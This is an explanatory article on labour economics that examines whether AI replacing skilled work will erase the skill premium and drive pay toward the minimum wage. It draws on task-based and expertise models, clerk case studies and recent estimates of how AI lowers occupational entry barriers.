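# Does AI that replaces skilled labour remove the skill premium and push work toward minimum-wage jobs?

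## What is the skill premium, and why might AI remove it?

The skill premium is how much more skilled workers earn than less skilled ones. In the United States, economists usually measure it by the college wage premium, the wage gap between college graduates and workers with only a high school diploma. They express it as a ratio or as a difference in the natural logarithms of wages, where a difference of 0.575 means graduates earn about 78% more. Much of the premium comes from scarcity. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but most people could quickly learn to be a guard, while few have the training to be a controller. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise*, by the MIT researchers Autor and Thompson (2024), gives median annual earnings of $36,370 for guards and $137,380 for controllers.

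One common worry is that artificial intelligence (AI) will end this scarcity. The argument has four steps:

1. AI does the skilled tasks in a job.
2. Skill stops being scarce, either because people without the old training can now do the job with AI's help or because AI does it without them.
3. Pay in skilled jobs falls toward pay in unskilled ones.
4. More and more people compete for the work that is left, and pay settles near the legal minimum.

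David Autor, a labour economist, has defended one part of this argument, that automation could make skills less scarce. On a podcast in July 2025, he said that rapid automation threatened to make people's valuable skills "highly abundant so they're no longer valuable", rather than to cause a shortage of work (NDTV, *AI To Create Mad Max-Like Future*, 2025).

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (Citrini Research, 2026) presents a fuller version as fiction. The investment research firm published it in February 2026 as a memo dated June 2028. In Fortune's (2026) summary, high-earning professionals move into gig work, which increases the supply of labour there and lowers wages across the whole economy. The firm calls this "a scenario, not a prediction".

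The minimum wage comes up mostly in discussions of programmers. In *Software development now costs less*, the software engineer Huntley writes that AI has "commoditised" the developer's skill and that developing software now costs $10.42 an hour, below the minimum wage. But $10.42 is the cost of producing software with AI, not a salary. It would set a developer's pay only if the developer sold exactly what the AI produces, and didn't also work out what the customer needs or take responsibility when the software breaks.

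The opposing claim is that automation moves workers into more valuable tasks. *AI's biggest impact may be making workers more valuable*, an essay from the Washington think tank AEI, compares AI to railroads, electricity and bar-code scanners, and argues that companies give AI the routine tasks while employees turn to "higher-value activities". History is the main support for this view. As Barnett (2025) notes in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, average wages rose over two centuries of automation, and high unemployment never became the lasting problem many people expected. However, Barnett doubts that this pattern will hold for much more capable AI.

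In July 2026, the Stanford economist Lukas Althoff argued that AI makes job tasks simpler, which lets lower-skilled workers move into better-paid roles and raises wages for everyone (summarised in Stanford, 2026). Both Althoff and Autor think AI could let many more people do work that used to need rare skills. Autor worries that this could reduce the pay for those skills, while Althoff focuses on the gains to people who enter that work.

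### Relative pay, real pay and the legal minimum

The four-step argument runs together three different events. Relative pay is what skilled workers earn compared with unskilled ones. Real pay is what a wage buys after inflation. The legal minimum is a number that legislators choose, and it has no fixed relation to either. Here are some invented hourly wages, in constant dollars, for a country with a legal minimum of $12:

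| Case | Skilled | Unskilled | Ratio | Log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40 | $20 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| Unskilled pay rises | $40 | $32 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| Everyone loses a quarter | $30 | $15 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| No premium, unskilled pay doubles | $40 | $40 | 1.00 | 0 |
| No premium, both at the legal minimum | $12 | $12 | 1.00 | 0 |

The premium is zero in both of the last two rows, even though living standards differ greatly between them. When everyone loses a quarter of their pay, the premium stays the same. So a shrinking premium is weak evidence that skilled workers are getting poorer, and they may be getting poorer even if the premium is steady.

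Althoff also expects the premium to shrink because pay rises at the bottom. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports the study's projection that lower-skilled workers would earn at least 15 to 45% more over a lifetime than they would without AI. The United States has already had a milder episode of this kind, and AI had little to do with it. In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Autor describes fairly strong wage growth in the bottom half of the distribution since about 2015. He credits much of the early growth to states that raised their minimum wages, and the later growth to a shortage of workers that began with the pandemic. In the first of those periods, the legal minimum narrowed wage gaps by raising the lowest wages, which is nearly the reverse of its role in the four-step argument.

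The last step of that argument also assumes that unskilled jobs pay about the minimum wage, which its defenders tend to leave out. Many pay more. The crossing guard's $36,370 is roughly $17.50 an hour over a full-time year, while the federal minimum in 2024 was $7.25 (some states set theirs much higher). An air traffic controller who lost the entire premium over a crossing guard would still earn well above the federal minimum. For their pay to fall to the minimum, something would have to push unskilled pay down too. In the Citrini scenario, displaced professionals do this by crowding into gig work.

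### The supply and demand for skill

Economists' standard way of thinking about the premium goes back to Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist who described a race between education and technology. Technology raises the demand for skilled workers and education raises their supply. When technology runs faster the premium grows, and when education runs faster it shrinks. Autor and Acemoglu (2023), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, give the usual formula:

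ln(wH/wL) = ((s − 1)/s) · ln(AH/AL) − (1/s) · ln(H/L)

- wH and wL are the wages of skilled and unskilled workers, so the left-hand side is the skill premium in logs.
- H and L are the quantities of skilled and unskilled labour.
- AH and AL are the productivity that technology gives to each kind of labour.
- s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers replace one kind of worker with the other when relative costs change. If s is 1.6, a 1% fall in the relative wage of skilled workers leads employers to use about 1.6% more skilled labour relative to unskilled.

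The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is that both kinds of labour go into producing a single output, with the same s at every mix of the two. The second is that employers hire each kind until one more worker adds just enough output to cover the wage. The ratio of the two wages then equals the ratio of what one more worker of each kind adds to output, and taking logs gives the expression above. Its first term represents demand and its second represents supply.

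Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy made the framework famous in 1992 by fitting it to US data for 1963 to 1987. Autor and Acemoglu repeated the exercise and found that the log premium would have risen by 0.027 a year if the relative supply of college workers had stayed constant, and that each 1% rise in that supply lowered the wage ratio by about 0.6%. The 0.6 is an estimate of 1/s, which puts s at about 1.6. Most economists accept a value between 1.4 and 2.5.

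The framework also fits much of the earlier history. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, Katz (2025) points to the spread of American high schools from about 1910, which greatly increased the supply of educated workers. Between 1910 and 1960, the wage premiums for high school graduates and white-collar workers fell substantially.

Now suppose that AI, rather than new graduates, adds 20% to the effective relative supply of skilled labour. Employers get as much extra skilled work as if they had 20% more skilled workers, while unskilled labour stays the same. The natural log of 1.2 is 0.182, and dividing that by 1.6 gives a fall of about 0.11 in the log premium. Skilled workers who had earned 78% more than unskilled workers would then earn about 59% more.

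That loss is noticeable but far from enough to eliminate the premium. To close a gap of 0.575, effective skilled labour would have to reach about two and a half times its starting level, or more than four times if s is 2.5. No school system could achieve this quickly. It is much less clear whether AI could, and an increase that large would be far outside the range of the data behind the formula.

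The same model also predicts how AI that replaces skilled workers would change real pay. Because skilled and unskilled workers are imperfect substitutes, extra skilled labour makes unskilled labour more valuable and raises unskilled wages. If skilled work, by people and AI together, earns half of all income, then the fall of 0.114 splits about evenly, with real pay dropping by around 6% for skilled workers, as the pessimists say, and rising by around 6% for unskilled workers.

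The argument so far assumes that AI replaces skilled workers. If AI instead makes each of them more productive, it belongs in AH and raises the premium when s is above 1. With s at 1.6, a 20% rise in AH/AL raises the log premium by about 0.07. With s below 1, it would lower the premium. The two camps seem to disagree mainly about whether AI replaces skilled workers or makes them more productive, at least on relative pay. *Artificial Intelligence and the Skill Premium*, a working paper that adds robots and AI to a model of this family, gives a related condition: AI lowers the premium as long as it is a closer substitute for high-skill workers than low-skill workers are. Simon Johnson, an MIT economist, uses the term "pro-worker AI" for the opposite case, in which, as MIT Sloan reports, AI raises the demand for human expertise and employers pay more for it.

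The formula overestimated the skill premium even before modern AI. Autor and Acemoglu note that it predicted a rise of 0.25 in the log premium between 1992 and 2008, when the actual rise was about 0.12, and Katz finds that it predicts too high a premium for the 2020s as well. A more serious problem for the present question is that technology in this model only ever makes workers more productive, so it can never reduce an unskilled worker's real wage. But real wages did fall for American men with little education. The model also cannot represent a machine that takes a task away from people.

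Autor and Acemoglu's alternative starts from tasks, which they arrange from simple to complex. Workers with low, middle and high skill each do the tasks where they have a comparative advantage, and machines do any task they can do more cheaply than all three groups. One group's pay relative to another's then depends on how many tasks each group does per worker. A machine that takes over middle tasks immediately lowers middle-skill pay, and the displaced workers move into simpler or more complex tasks. If they are better suited to the simpler ones, most of them move there, like a former manager who now drives a delivery truck.

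If AI takes over tasks at the complex end, the workers it displaces have no harder tasks to move up to. Unless new, harder tasks appear, they can only crowd into the complex tasks that remain or move down to simpler ones. The optimists are in effect counting on such new tasks appearing, or on AI leaving enough of the old ones to people.

### What AI exposure measures

Much of the research on AI and pay begins by sorting occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up, or that people already use it for. One of the two main sources of these estimates is ratings, in which people or language models go through a list of each occupation's tasks and judge which ones AI could help with. One such study, which appears in lecture slides from MIT (2026), found that 18.5% of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed, assuming firms build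 part of the additional software they would need.

The other source is records of actual use. Anthropic, an AI company, publishes an index that matches conversations with its Claude models to the task lists in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. In the first release, from February 2025, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of the conversations but only 3.4% of the workforce. The Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, compared this index with a leading set of ratings and found notable disagreement, although both measures place programmers among the most exposed workers. The usage records leave out Anthropic's business customers, and results also vary between chatbots. A separate study found that programming made up only 4.2% of prompts to ChatGPT.

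Even a more accurate exposure score wouldn't show whether pay will rise or fall. In the interview with Mounk, Autor contrasts taxi driving and accounting, both of which technology changed a great deal. Taxi drivers used to need to know the streets. Ride-hailing apps removed that requirement, so many more people could drive for a living, and existing drivers faced more competition. In accounting, computers took over much of the bookkeeping and left the planning and forecasting, which are harder. A count of affected tasks could be high for both occupations. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that wages depend on which tasks a machine takes as well as how many. McKay (2026), in *How much of your job will AI take over*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed, reports that wages rise on average in occupations with automated tasks, but they could still fall in many occupations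 where automation removes the need for a skill, as it did in taxi driving.

The number of skilled workers firms need also depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose AI lets programmers work 11% faster and the price of software drops by 10%. If the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy 5% more software, and firms need fewer programmers to write it. If it is 2, customers buy 20% more, and firms need more programmers. Crane and Soto think the second case is more likely in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products, but they don't claim to know in advance which case applies to coding.

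## When does automating part of a job lower its pay?

Many economists who study automation use the task model, in which machines do any task they can do more cheaply than people. Acemoglu did much to develop it, first with Autor and then with Pascual Restrepo. When a machine takes over a task, workers lose the income they earned from it (the displacement effect). But output also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more and the firm needs more people for the tasks that machines can't do (the productivity effect).

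Either effect can outweigh the other, because the average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the share of output that goes to workers. Suppose a business produces $100 an hour per worker and pays out 60% of it, so the average wage is $60. If automation cuts the workers' share to 54%, output per worker has to reach about $111 to keep the wage at $60. If it reaches $120, pay rises to about $65, and if it reaches only $105, pay falls to about $57. Economists call the last case "so-so" automation, where the machine is barely better than the people it replaces. In *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides, Autor and Thompson (2026) describe automation in this model as "first-order bad, second-order okay", because workers are certain to lose tasks but the productivity gain may not make up for the loss.

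The task model mainly measures how much work machines take over. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that the nature of the remaining work may also change. In accounting and taxi driving, it changed in opposite directions.

### Expertise and bundled tasks

Autor and Thompson build a model around this point in *Expertise*, the 2025 paper behind those slides. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by the expertise required and place workers on the same scale. A worker can do any task at or below their own level and none above it. Each occupation is a bundle of tasks, and everyone in it has to do all the tasks that machines haven't taken over. They assume that every occupation also includes some generic work, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do and that machines will never take over.

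Machines in the model start with the easier expert tasks and work upward. Let I be the hardest task that machines can do, φ the hardest task in an occupation, and e a worker's expertise. The worker can hold a job in the occupation if

max(e, I) ≥ φ

In other words, either the worker or a machine must be able to do the hardest task.

Suppose an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6. The model spreads workers evenly along the scale, so 40% of them qualify. If machines improve from 0.3 to 0.5, they take over much of the job, but the hardest task still needs a person, so the same 40% qualify. These workers each produce more because they can concentrate on the harder tasks while machines do the rest, and their pay rises.

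Once machines reach 0.6, only generic work is left, so everyone qualifies. Employment jumps as people move in from other low-paid jobs, and pay drops until it is no higher than in any other job that requires no expertise. The people who enter gain, while those who had the old expertise lose. A technology that improves steadily can therefore raise an occupation's pay for years and then cut it suddenly.

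This is close to the first three steps of the pessimists' argument, but the model doesn't support the fourth. In the model, the wage for generic work rises as automation spreads, because the outputs of different occupations complement each other, so greater productivity in one makes the others more valuable. A displaced expert still falls to the unskilled wage, but that wage is rising. This result depends on people keeping the generic tasks and on machines being productive enough, so it may not hold for AI.

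Autor and Thompson test two predictions about gradual change that they draw from their model. Removing tasks that need more expertise than the occupation's average should lower pay and raise employment, and removing tasks that need less should raise pay and lower employment. These predictions follow from the model less closely than they appear to. In the model, entry to an occupation depends on its hardest task, but the data measure the average expertise its tasks require. Removing easy tasks in the model also doesn't shrink the group of people who qualify, and employment in the occupation stays constant, falling only relative to occupations that have opened up to everyone.

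### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

The paper's main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who did similar routine work in 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and computed prices. Computers took over much of this work in both occupations. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, which needs specialised knowledge, while inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing.

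| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks were the better-paid group in 1980. By 2018 accounting clerks earned 46% more than they did.

A change in demand for an occupation normally moves its pay and employment in the same direction. In each of these two occupations they moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the supply of qualified workers changed. The expertise model explains this well, because more people could do the inventory job once scanners and software handled the tracking and pricing. But the number of inventory clerks could also have risen and their pay fallen for other reasons, such as people who had lost factory or office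 jobs moving into stockrooms. Autor and Thompson cite work by Acemoglu and Restrepo which suggests that workers displaced from routine jobs mainly push down the pay of less-educated workers. We can't tell from two occupations how much of the fall in pay came from each cause.

The slides also compare proofreaders with taxi drivers and chauffeurs between 1980 and 2018. The number of proofreaders fell by 60%, while their real pay rose by 44%, compared with about 20% in other occupations. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs more than tripled, and their real pay rose by 16%. Their pay therefore grew more slowly than other workers' pay, but it did not fall in real terms, as the inventory clerks' pay did.

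Automation's effect on pay can also reverse within one occupation. In their 2026 essay, Autor and Thompson describe how inventory systems at Amazon and similar companies removed most of the thinking from warehouse work. Amazon now wants robots to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs. Robots would take the physical tasks, which need the least expertise, and they suggest that the remaining jobs could become more technical and better paid. Most current warehouse workers would gain little, since there would be far fewer of those jobs.

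### Measuring expertise from words

To test the predictions across every occupation, Autor and Thompson measured expertise using the words in official task descriptions. Experts develop special words for things they discuss often and other people rarely do, so an expert word tends to be uncommon and to appear in only a few subjects. "Elasticity", for example, usually indicates economics. "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but it appears in law, medicine and literature, so it is a weak sign of expertise.

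The scores come from a word-frequency guide for educators, based on 60,000 samples of text. In the guide, "color" is almost 1,000 times as common as "luminance". A task's expertise is the average score of its words, and an occupation's expertise is the average across its tasks. Expertise is measured in standard deviations across occupations in 1980.

The measure is rough. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Managers score too low because their task descriptions are full of vague phrases like "improve efficiency". The authors suspect that vague descriptions matter less when they follow one occupation over time, since the resulting errors largely cancel out if the description is vague in both years.

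They then compared the government's task lists from 1977 and 2018. The two lists often describe the same task in different words, so they used an OpenAI language model to convert each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A 1977 task with no close match in 2018 counts as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 counts as added. They chose the cut-off for a close match after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. For file clerks, operating a keypunch to enter data on cards counts as removed, and entering data into computer systems counts as added. This is arguably the same task with a new tool, so some of the measured turnover may reflect new equipment rather than new work.

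### How large are the effects?

The final dataset covers 303 US occupations, with pay and employment for 1980 and 2018. Occupations that need one standard deviation more expertise had log wages 0.16 higher in 1980 and 0.31 higher in 2018. With controls for education and broad occupation group, these figures fall to 0.07 and 0.12. (The 2026 essay gives 16 to 31% as the range after such controls, but in the paper those are the estimates without them.)

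The changes over time matter more for this question. The table shows the paper's main estimates. Each estimate controls for the variable in the other row and for broad occupation group. Small log changes are approximately equal to percentage changes.

| Change in the occupation | Predicted change in log pay | Predicted change in log employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +0.018 | −0.051 |
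| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +0.033 | +0.143 |

Both rows fit the theory. When a job requires more expertise, pay rises and employment falls, which is consistent with fewer people being able to do it. Pay and employment both rise when a job gains tasks, which is consistent with employers wanting more of the work.

The pay effects are statistically solid but not very large. On its own, the change in expertise accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation in pay growth between occupations. The clerks illustrate the mechanism well, but their pay diverged much more than the average estimate implies. Their log pay diverged by 0.47. For expertise alone to produce that gap, the two occupations would have had to move apart by about 2.7 standard deviations, twice the distance between an occupation at the 25th percentile of expertise and one at the 75th.

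It is also unclear whose pay changed. An occupation's average pay can fall because the people already in it earn less, or because newcomers with less expertise bring the average down. Autor and Thompson find signs of both but can't separate them with confidence. The difference matters to experienced workers who wonder what AI will do to their own salaries.

Correlations like these could also reflect other changes in the same occupations, so the paper includes a test meant to isolate the effect of automation. Routine tasks made up half of all listed tasks in 1977 and two thirds of those that later disappeared. For each occupation, the authors calculated how average expertise would change if all its 1977 routine tasks disappeared. The results vary a lot, even between similar jobs. According to the slides, accounting clerks and payroll clerks were at the 28th and 33rd percentiles of pay in 1980,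 but losing all routine tasks would raise average expertise by about two standard deviations for accounting clerks and lower it by about two for payroll clerks.

Relative pay rose in occupations that this calculation predicted would gain expertise and fell in those it predicted would lose it. The employment result is weaker. In the full sample, the estimate is close to zero (−0.016, with a standard error of 0.040). It becomes large and significant (−0.16) only when the sample excludes telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and lathe and milling machine operators. These four occupations were left out because automation and trade nearly eliminated them, while the model assumes that some generic work always remains. But the near-disappearance of an occupation is one of the outcomes people fear from AI, so the exclusion matters.

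There is also early evidence from AI. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Wages rose where AI could do the less skilled parts of a job and fell where it could do the specialised parts, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the rise was slight over the first two and a half years.

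The same study's employment results conflict with Autor and Thompson's model, which predicts that occupations grow when automation lowers the expertise they require. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of this research, reports that only this kind of automation predicts job losses. One possible reason is that employers can stop advertising for specialists within months but may take years to redesign a job and recruit people who previously wouldn't have qualified. If so, the early phase of AI could lower pay without creating the new openings the model predicts.

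### If customers don't want much more

Autor and Thompson assume that the elasticity of demand is above one for every occupation's output. Suppose machines let a fixed group of workers produce 10% more. If the elasticity is 4, the value in their simulations, the price falls by about 2% and revenue rises by about 7%. If it is 0.5, the price has to fall by about 17% before customers buy the extra output, and revenue drops by 9%. That revenue has to cover both the workers' pay and the machine owners' share. So when the elasticity is below one, automating only the easy tasks can still lower pay.

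The authors acknowledge that limited demand for bookkeeping might explain part of what happened to accounting clerks, since businesses would need fewer clerks once each could do more. This fits the loss of half a million jobs better than the formal model does, because in that model the number of workers in such an occupation stays constant. But weak demand alone should also have lowered clerks' pay, which instead rose by 39%. I think the two explanations probably combine, with firms needing fewer clerks and keeping those who could do the harder work. Average pay could then have risen a good deal even if few individual clerks got a large raise.

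### When firms can split the job

In the model, each bundle of tasks is also fixed, but firms can change which tasks a job includes. Suppose a job involves four hours a day of expert work, at a going rate of $50 an hour, and four hours of simple work that others would do for $20 an hour. Employing one person for all of it costs $400 a day, because the firm pays the expert rate for the simple work too. Splitting the job between two people costs $280. The firm keeps the job whole only if handing work from one person to the other would cost more than the $120 a day it would save.

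*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models this trade-off. In the model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, and each hand-off between workers loses context that the next worker has to reconstruct. AI that reduces this loss, say by summarising a case file, can lead firms to split jobs even if it automates nothing. Automation can also broaden a job when running the machine requires knowledge that only the current worker has.

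When AI takes over the skilled part of a job, the firm can have more reason to split the remaining tasks among different workers. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), part of the cost of a hand-off between workers is the wages paid for the time it takes. If the remaining tasks require less skill, those wages are lower, so splitting the job costs less.

The effect on pay depends on how easily the job's tasks can be separated. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) compares jobs in which AI can do one task alone with jobs in which it can only assist the person doing the whole job. In the first kind, AI narrows the job, and workers are worse off if demand is inelastic enough. In the second, workers keep the whole job and do it better, so AI's skill at an expert task need not lower the entry barrier. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, summarising a talk on this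 research, gives radiology as an example. Radiologists read scans, but they also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them, but the specialty is among the best paid and is hiring at record levels.

Law can also keep a job's tasks together. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the expertise a job requires depends on licensing as well as technology. Autor and Thompson expect that AI diagnosis could lower doctors' pay and raise that of nurse practitioners, who could take on work now reserved for doctors. But this would happen only if regulators allowed it, and they expect medical guilds to resist. Gans finds that this kind of protection may preserve the top job while eliminating the job of the less expert workers who used to do the automated task. For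 instance, a rule that only lawyers may use a drafting tool might protect lawyers but harm paralegals.

### When AI takes hard and easy tasks together

Earlier software could follow only rules that programmers had written, so it mostly took over routine tasks. Modern AI learns from examples and can do many tasks that nobody knows how to write as rules. It may therefore take over both expert and inexpert tasks from the same job, which makes the predictions harder to apply.

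Suppose a job has five tasks, which need expertise of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If AI takes the first and the last, the average stays at 3, so a measure like Autor and Thompson's would show no change in expertise. But the hardest remaining task is now a 4, so more people can do the job, and under the formal model its pay should come under downward pressure. If AI instead takes the first four tasks, the average rises to 5, but the job is no easier to enter. Workers who can do the remaining task might then earn more, if customers want enough of it to keep them busy.

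AI might also remove tasks evenly across the range of difficulty, so that the average and hardest tasks stay about as difficult as before. The number of tasks would then matter most, as in the ordinary task model. If losing tasks has an equal and opposite effect to gaining them, a 10% loss would lower log pay by about 0.03 and log employment by about 0.14. The employment estimate has better support, because when Autor and Thompson estimate the effect of removed tasks separately, the fall in pay is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

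Whether a task counts as expert also depends on who does it. The essay's example is basic coding, which is a minor task for a senior software engineer but the main skill of a junior one, so a tool that automates it could raise the senior engineer's pay and lower the junior's. An exposure score for "programmers" would average the two.

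## How far could AI lower the barriers to skilled occupations?

Earlier software opened occupations to more people mostly by automating the hardest tasks. Generative AI can also help people with tasks they still do themselves. For example, a paralegal with a capable AI assistant might draft documents that used to need a lawyer. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) adds this second effect to Autor and Thompson's expertise model and estimates how many more people could qualify for each occupation in the United States.

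### From easier tasks to more competitors

The estimate starts from the 19,265 tasks that the O*NET database lists for 923 occupations. The authors had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, rate the expertise each task needs from 1 to 5, and then turned the ratings into months of training. A typical task at level 3 takes four months to learn, one at level 4 takes a year, and one at level 5 takes five years. An occupation's entry barrier is the average across its tasks. (Autor and Thompson's formal model uses the hardest task instead, but Hosseini and Lichtinger get similar results when they give hard tasks more weight.)

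AI then changes the barrier in two ways. It removes the tasks it can do almost alone, about 21% of the total, and makes the remaining tasks easier. To measure the second effect, the authors had GPT-5.2 rate every task again as if the worker had a capable AI assistant. Of the tasks first rated level 4, 79% dropped to level 3, which would cut the training for a typical one from a year to four months. Most of the fall in barriers comes from tasks becoming easier. These ratings are a language model's guesses about how much language models help, and the authors admit that such guesses are hard to check.

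The paper turns the ratings into two indices for each occupation:

- The potential supply shift (PSS) is the share of the workforce that falls short of the old barrier but meets the new one. If 20% of workers qualified before and 31% qualify now, PSS is 0.11, which is also the average across occupations.
- The potential productivity gain (PPG) is the share of working time that AI saves. It averages 0.17.

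To a first approximation, the change in an occupation's log wage is a productivity term minus a supply term:

Δ ln w ≈ [(σ − 1)/(σ + ε)] · PPG − [1/(σ + ε)] · m · (PSS/L)

- σ is the elasticity of substitution between the outputs of different occupations, or how easily buyers switch from one to another when relative prices change.
- ε is the percentage rise in the number of people who want to work in the occupation when its wage rises by 1%.
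- m is the share of newly qualified people who would take a job there at the current wage.
- L is the share of the workforce already in the occupation.

Suppose an occupation employs 1% of the workforce, PSS is 0.11, and 3% of the newly qualified people want to join. Then m · PSS/L is 0.33, so the occupation attracts a third more workers at its current wage, which pushes pay down. AI also lets each worker produce more. The extra output lowers the price of what they produce, but revenue per worker still rises if σ is above 1.

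Pay falls only if the number of workers grows by a larger proportion than (σ − 1) · PPG. Hosseini and Lichtinger set σ at 5, so in an occupation with the average PPG, the workforce would have to grow by more than 68% before pay fell. In the example, pay would rise.

Two occupations can have the same AI exposure and very different supply shifts. AI could automate about 30% of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. For teaching assistants, these tasks include grading and preparing course material, which are among the harder parts of the job, so the share of the workforce that could do the job rises by almost 30 percentage points. For engineers, AI mostly takes over documentation and record keeping, so the remaining work is harder on average. Even a somewhat lower barrier would let in hardly anyone, because few people have nearly enough expertise to be an aerospace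 engineer, so the engineers' PSS is close to zero.

### Who gains when barriers fall

Hosseini and Lichtinger then put both indices into a model of the whole labour market, in which people choose among the occupations they qualify for. The table shows the results after everyone has adjusted, with the paper's log wages converted to percentage changes.

| What AI does in the model | 10th percentile wage | Median wage | 90th percentile wage | Variance of log wages (0.201 before AI) |
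|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers barriers only | +11% | +8% | +1% | 0.187 |
| Raises productivity only | +6% | +14% | +29% | 0.253 |
| Both | +21% | +25% | +32% | 0.230 |

The model sets the general wage level by normalisation, so the differences across each row are more reliable than the size of the wage rises.

When AI only lowers barriers, pay rises in the lowest-paid occupations because workers leave for better jobs and employers have fewer people to hire. Pay falls in middle and upper-middle occupations because more people qualify for them. It hardly changes at the very top, where few additional people qualify. The median wage still rises because many workers move into better occupations, but those who already worked in the middle occupations and stay there earn less.

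Productivity gains, by contrast, are larger in occupations that need more expertise. Workers in upper-middle occupations become more productive, but new entrants make their skills less scarce. Almost no new workers enter the very top occupations, so workers there keep nearly all of their gain. Inequality therefore rises, and the 90th percentile wage goes from about 3.2 times the 10th percentile wage before AI to about 3.5 times after.

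Another version of the model follows workers over time and covers only entry into occupations. It sorts jobs into 94 groups and uses a language model's estimates of how long it takes to retrain from each group to every other. In this model, AI cuts the average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89, which lowers the variance of log wages between occupations by about 9% in the long run. Half of that fall happens in the first five years and 80% within nine.

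Many workers change occupations. The number of lawyers and judges more than doubles, and their pay falls by about 17%. Computer occupations grow by 40%, and their pay falls by about 7%. Jobs moving goods by hand lose 1.8 million workers, and pay for those jobs rises by about 5%. Here people leave low-paid work and the newcomers to professional jobs lower pay there, whereas the pessimists argue that displaced professionals will crowd into low-paid work.

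But neither version includes the displacement effect, which pessimists worry about most, so Hosseini and Lichtinger's main results describe an economy where AI helps people get into skilled jobs and never takes those jobs away. When they added displacement to the first version, they found that it could either raise inequality a lot or reduce it, depending on how cheaply AI replaces labour and how much more customers then buy.

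### Why other models disagree

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, also model AI as lowering the barriers to skilled work, but they find that inequality falls. Stanford's optimistic summary is based on this research. In the paper's June 2026 version, moderate AI progress raises average wages by 28% and lowers the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile wage by 24%. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's combined scenario, that ratio rises by about 9%.

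In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI reduces inequality through "simplification", which lowers the skill a task requires and so helps less skilled workers most. Without it, inequality would rise slightly here too. Simplification lowers average wages by about 3%, because people who do fewer demanding tasks learn less at work. Average wages still rise overall because AI makes workers faster and does some tasks more cheaply.

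Much of the disagreement seems to come from different values of σ. Althoff and Reichardt set it at 1.57, the midpoint of two published estimates. If σ is that low, buyers don't switch much toward an occupation whose output gets cheaper, so most of its productivity gain goes to customers as lower prices. With this value in Hosseini and Lichtinger's formula, an average occupation's pay falls once its workforce grows by about 10%, rather than 68%. Pay would therefore fall in the earlier example, where the workforce grew by a third.

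Hosseini and Lichtinger call 5 a standard value for σ, and Autor and Thompson use 4 in their simulations. Buyers can probably switch more easily between narrow occupations than between broad ones, which favours a higher value, but Althoff and Reichardt's figure has more direct evidence behind it. Hosseini and Lichtinger also report that, even with σ at 5, the productivity and entry effects on how steeply pay rises with expertise are close in size. A much lower σ would probably reverse their conclusion about inequality.

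Hosseini and Lichtinger also assume that AI saves the most time in expert occupations, whereas the productivity gains in Althoff and Reichardt's paper are roughly even across the wage scale. Hosseini and Lichtinger treat everyone in an occupation as earning the same wage. Althoff and Reichardt let pay differ within occupations, so their measure of inequality also falls when AI helps a weak analyst catch up with a strong one.

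*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025), a discussion paper from the research institute RF Berlin, holds the price of each occupation's output fixed. This is like making σ infinite, so the supply term in the formula disappears, and newcomers in the model can enter an occupation without lowering anyone's pay. The simplification is reasonable because the paper is meant to isolate how automation changes the mix of tasks within a job, but it rules out the competition that the pessimists predict.

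Freund and Mann also let workers' expertise vary by task, so someone can be excellent at processing documents and poor with clients. In their projection, language models take over much of the information processing in office jobs. Workers who chose those jobs because they were good at information processing leave and lose pay, while colleagues who are better with customers stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who switch in from other occupations, because language models now do the task that kept them out. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people now hold the jobs. An individual could therefore lose a lot of pay even if official figures show no fall in their occupation's average wage.

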